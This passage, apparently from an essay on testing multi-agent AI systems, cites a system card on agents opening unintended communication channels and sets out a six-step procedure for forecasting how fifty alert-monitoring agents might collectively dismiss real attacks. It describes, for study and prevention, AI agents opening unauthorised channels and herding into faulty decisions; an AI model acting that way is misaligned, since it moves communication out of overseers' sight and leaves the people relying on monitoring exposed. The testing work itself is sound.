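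The following week, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a section on unintended communication between agents, covering searches that agents start on their own and their engagement with messages from external agents. A laboratory can measure both tendencies in one agent and could use the results in a forecast. Another section covers forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating OpenAI's internal coding traffic, which may make test prompts more like real ones.

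Even a rare tendency matters when many copies of a model are running. If one agent in a thousand would open an unauthorised channel, a set of 100 single-agent tests has about a 90% chance of missing it. Among 1,000 independent agents, there is a 63% chance that at least one would open a channel. What happens next depends on how the others respond, so a low rate in single-agent tests isn't enough to call a large group safe.

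Developers already use larger groups of agents than most published tests do. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system. Anthropic's game-building experiment used at most 80.

### A procedure before deployment

The following steps combine methods that researchers have mostly tested separately and in simpler settings. The example is a developer who wants fifty copies of a model to monitor security alerts.

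1. **Probe in the deployment prompt.** She first decides which outcome would be unacceptable, such as more than forty agents dismissing a genuine attack. She then sends the full deployment prompt to one copy many times, with the same tools, option order, temperature and reasoning settings. She shouldn't shorten the prompt, since small changes in wording took one model from constant deadlock to none.

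2. **Vary the social information.** She changes how many other agents dismissed the alert, and then the order of their decisions, their names and their reasons. The histories should include disagreements and failures, because a model's bias may appear only after them. She uses the most repeats where the answer changes fastest.

3. **Forecast.** She puts the measured responses into a simulation of a small group and of all fifty agents, with several starting states and a few committed agents. Before any live run, she writes down the forecast, the error she will accept and a simple competing guess, such as the isolated preference.

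4. **Run a small group.** She runs perhaps ten agents in an environment cut off from real systems, for long enough to fill their memories. A few runs can calibrate the response function, but rare outcomes need many more. If 60 independent runs produce no unacceptable outcome, she can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 5% for groups of that size.

5. **Compare.** If the forecast misses, she sends prompts from the group's logs to a single copy. If the copy answers differently from the live agents, the settings or software probably differ. If its answers match theirs but not those from step 2, the invented histories left something out. If all the answers agree, the error is in the calculation. Once the forecast works, she tests it on a larger group before moving to fifty.

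6. **Repeat after any change of model or prompt.** New tools, longer memories and visible agent names also count as changes. She can keep a small set of prompts from step 2 with their earlier answers and run these first. A clear shift means that she needs a new forecast and new group runs. If the answers stay the same, she still repeats a few group runs, because the stored prompts may not cover the situations that the change creates.
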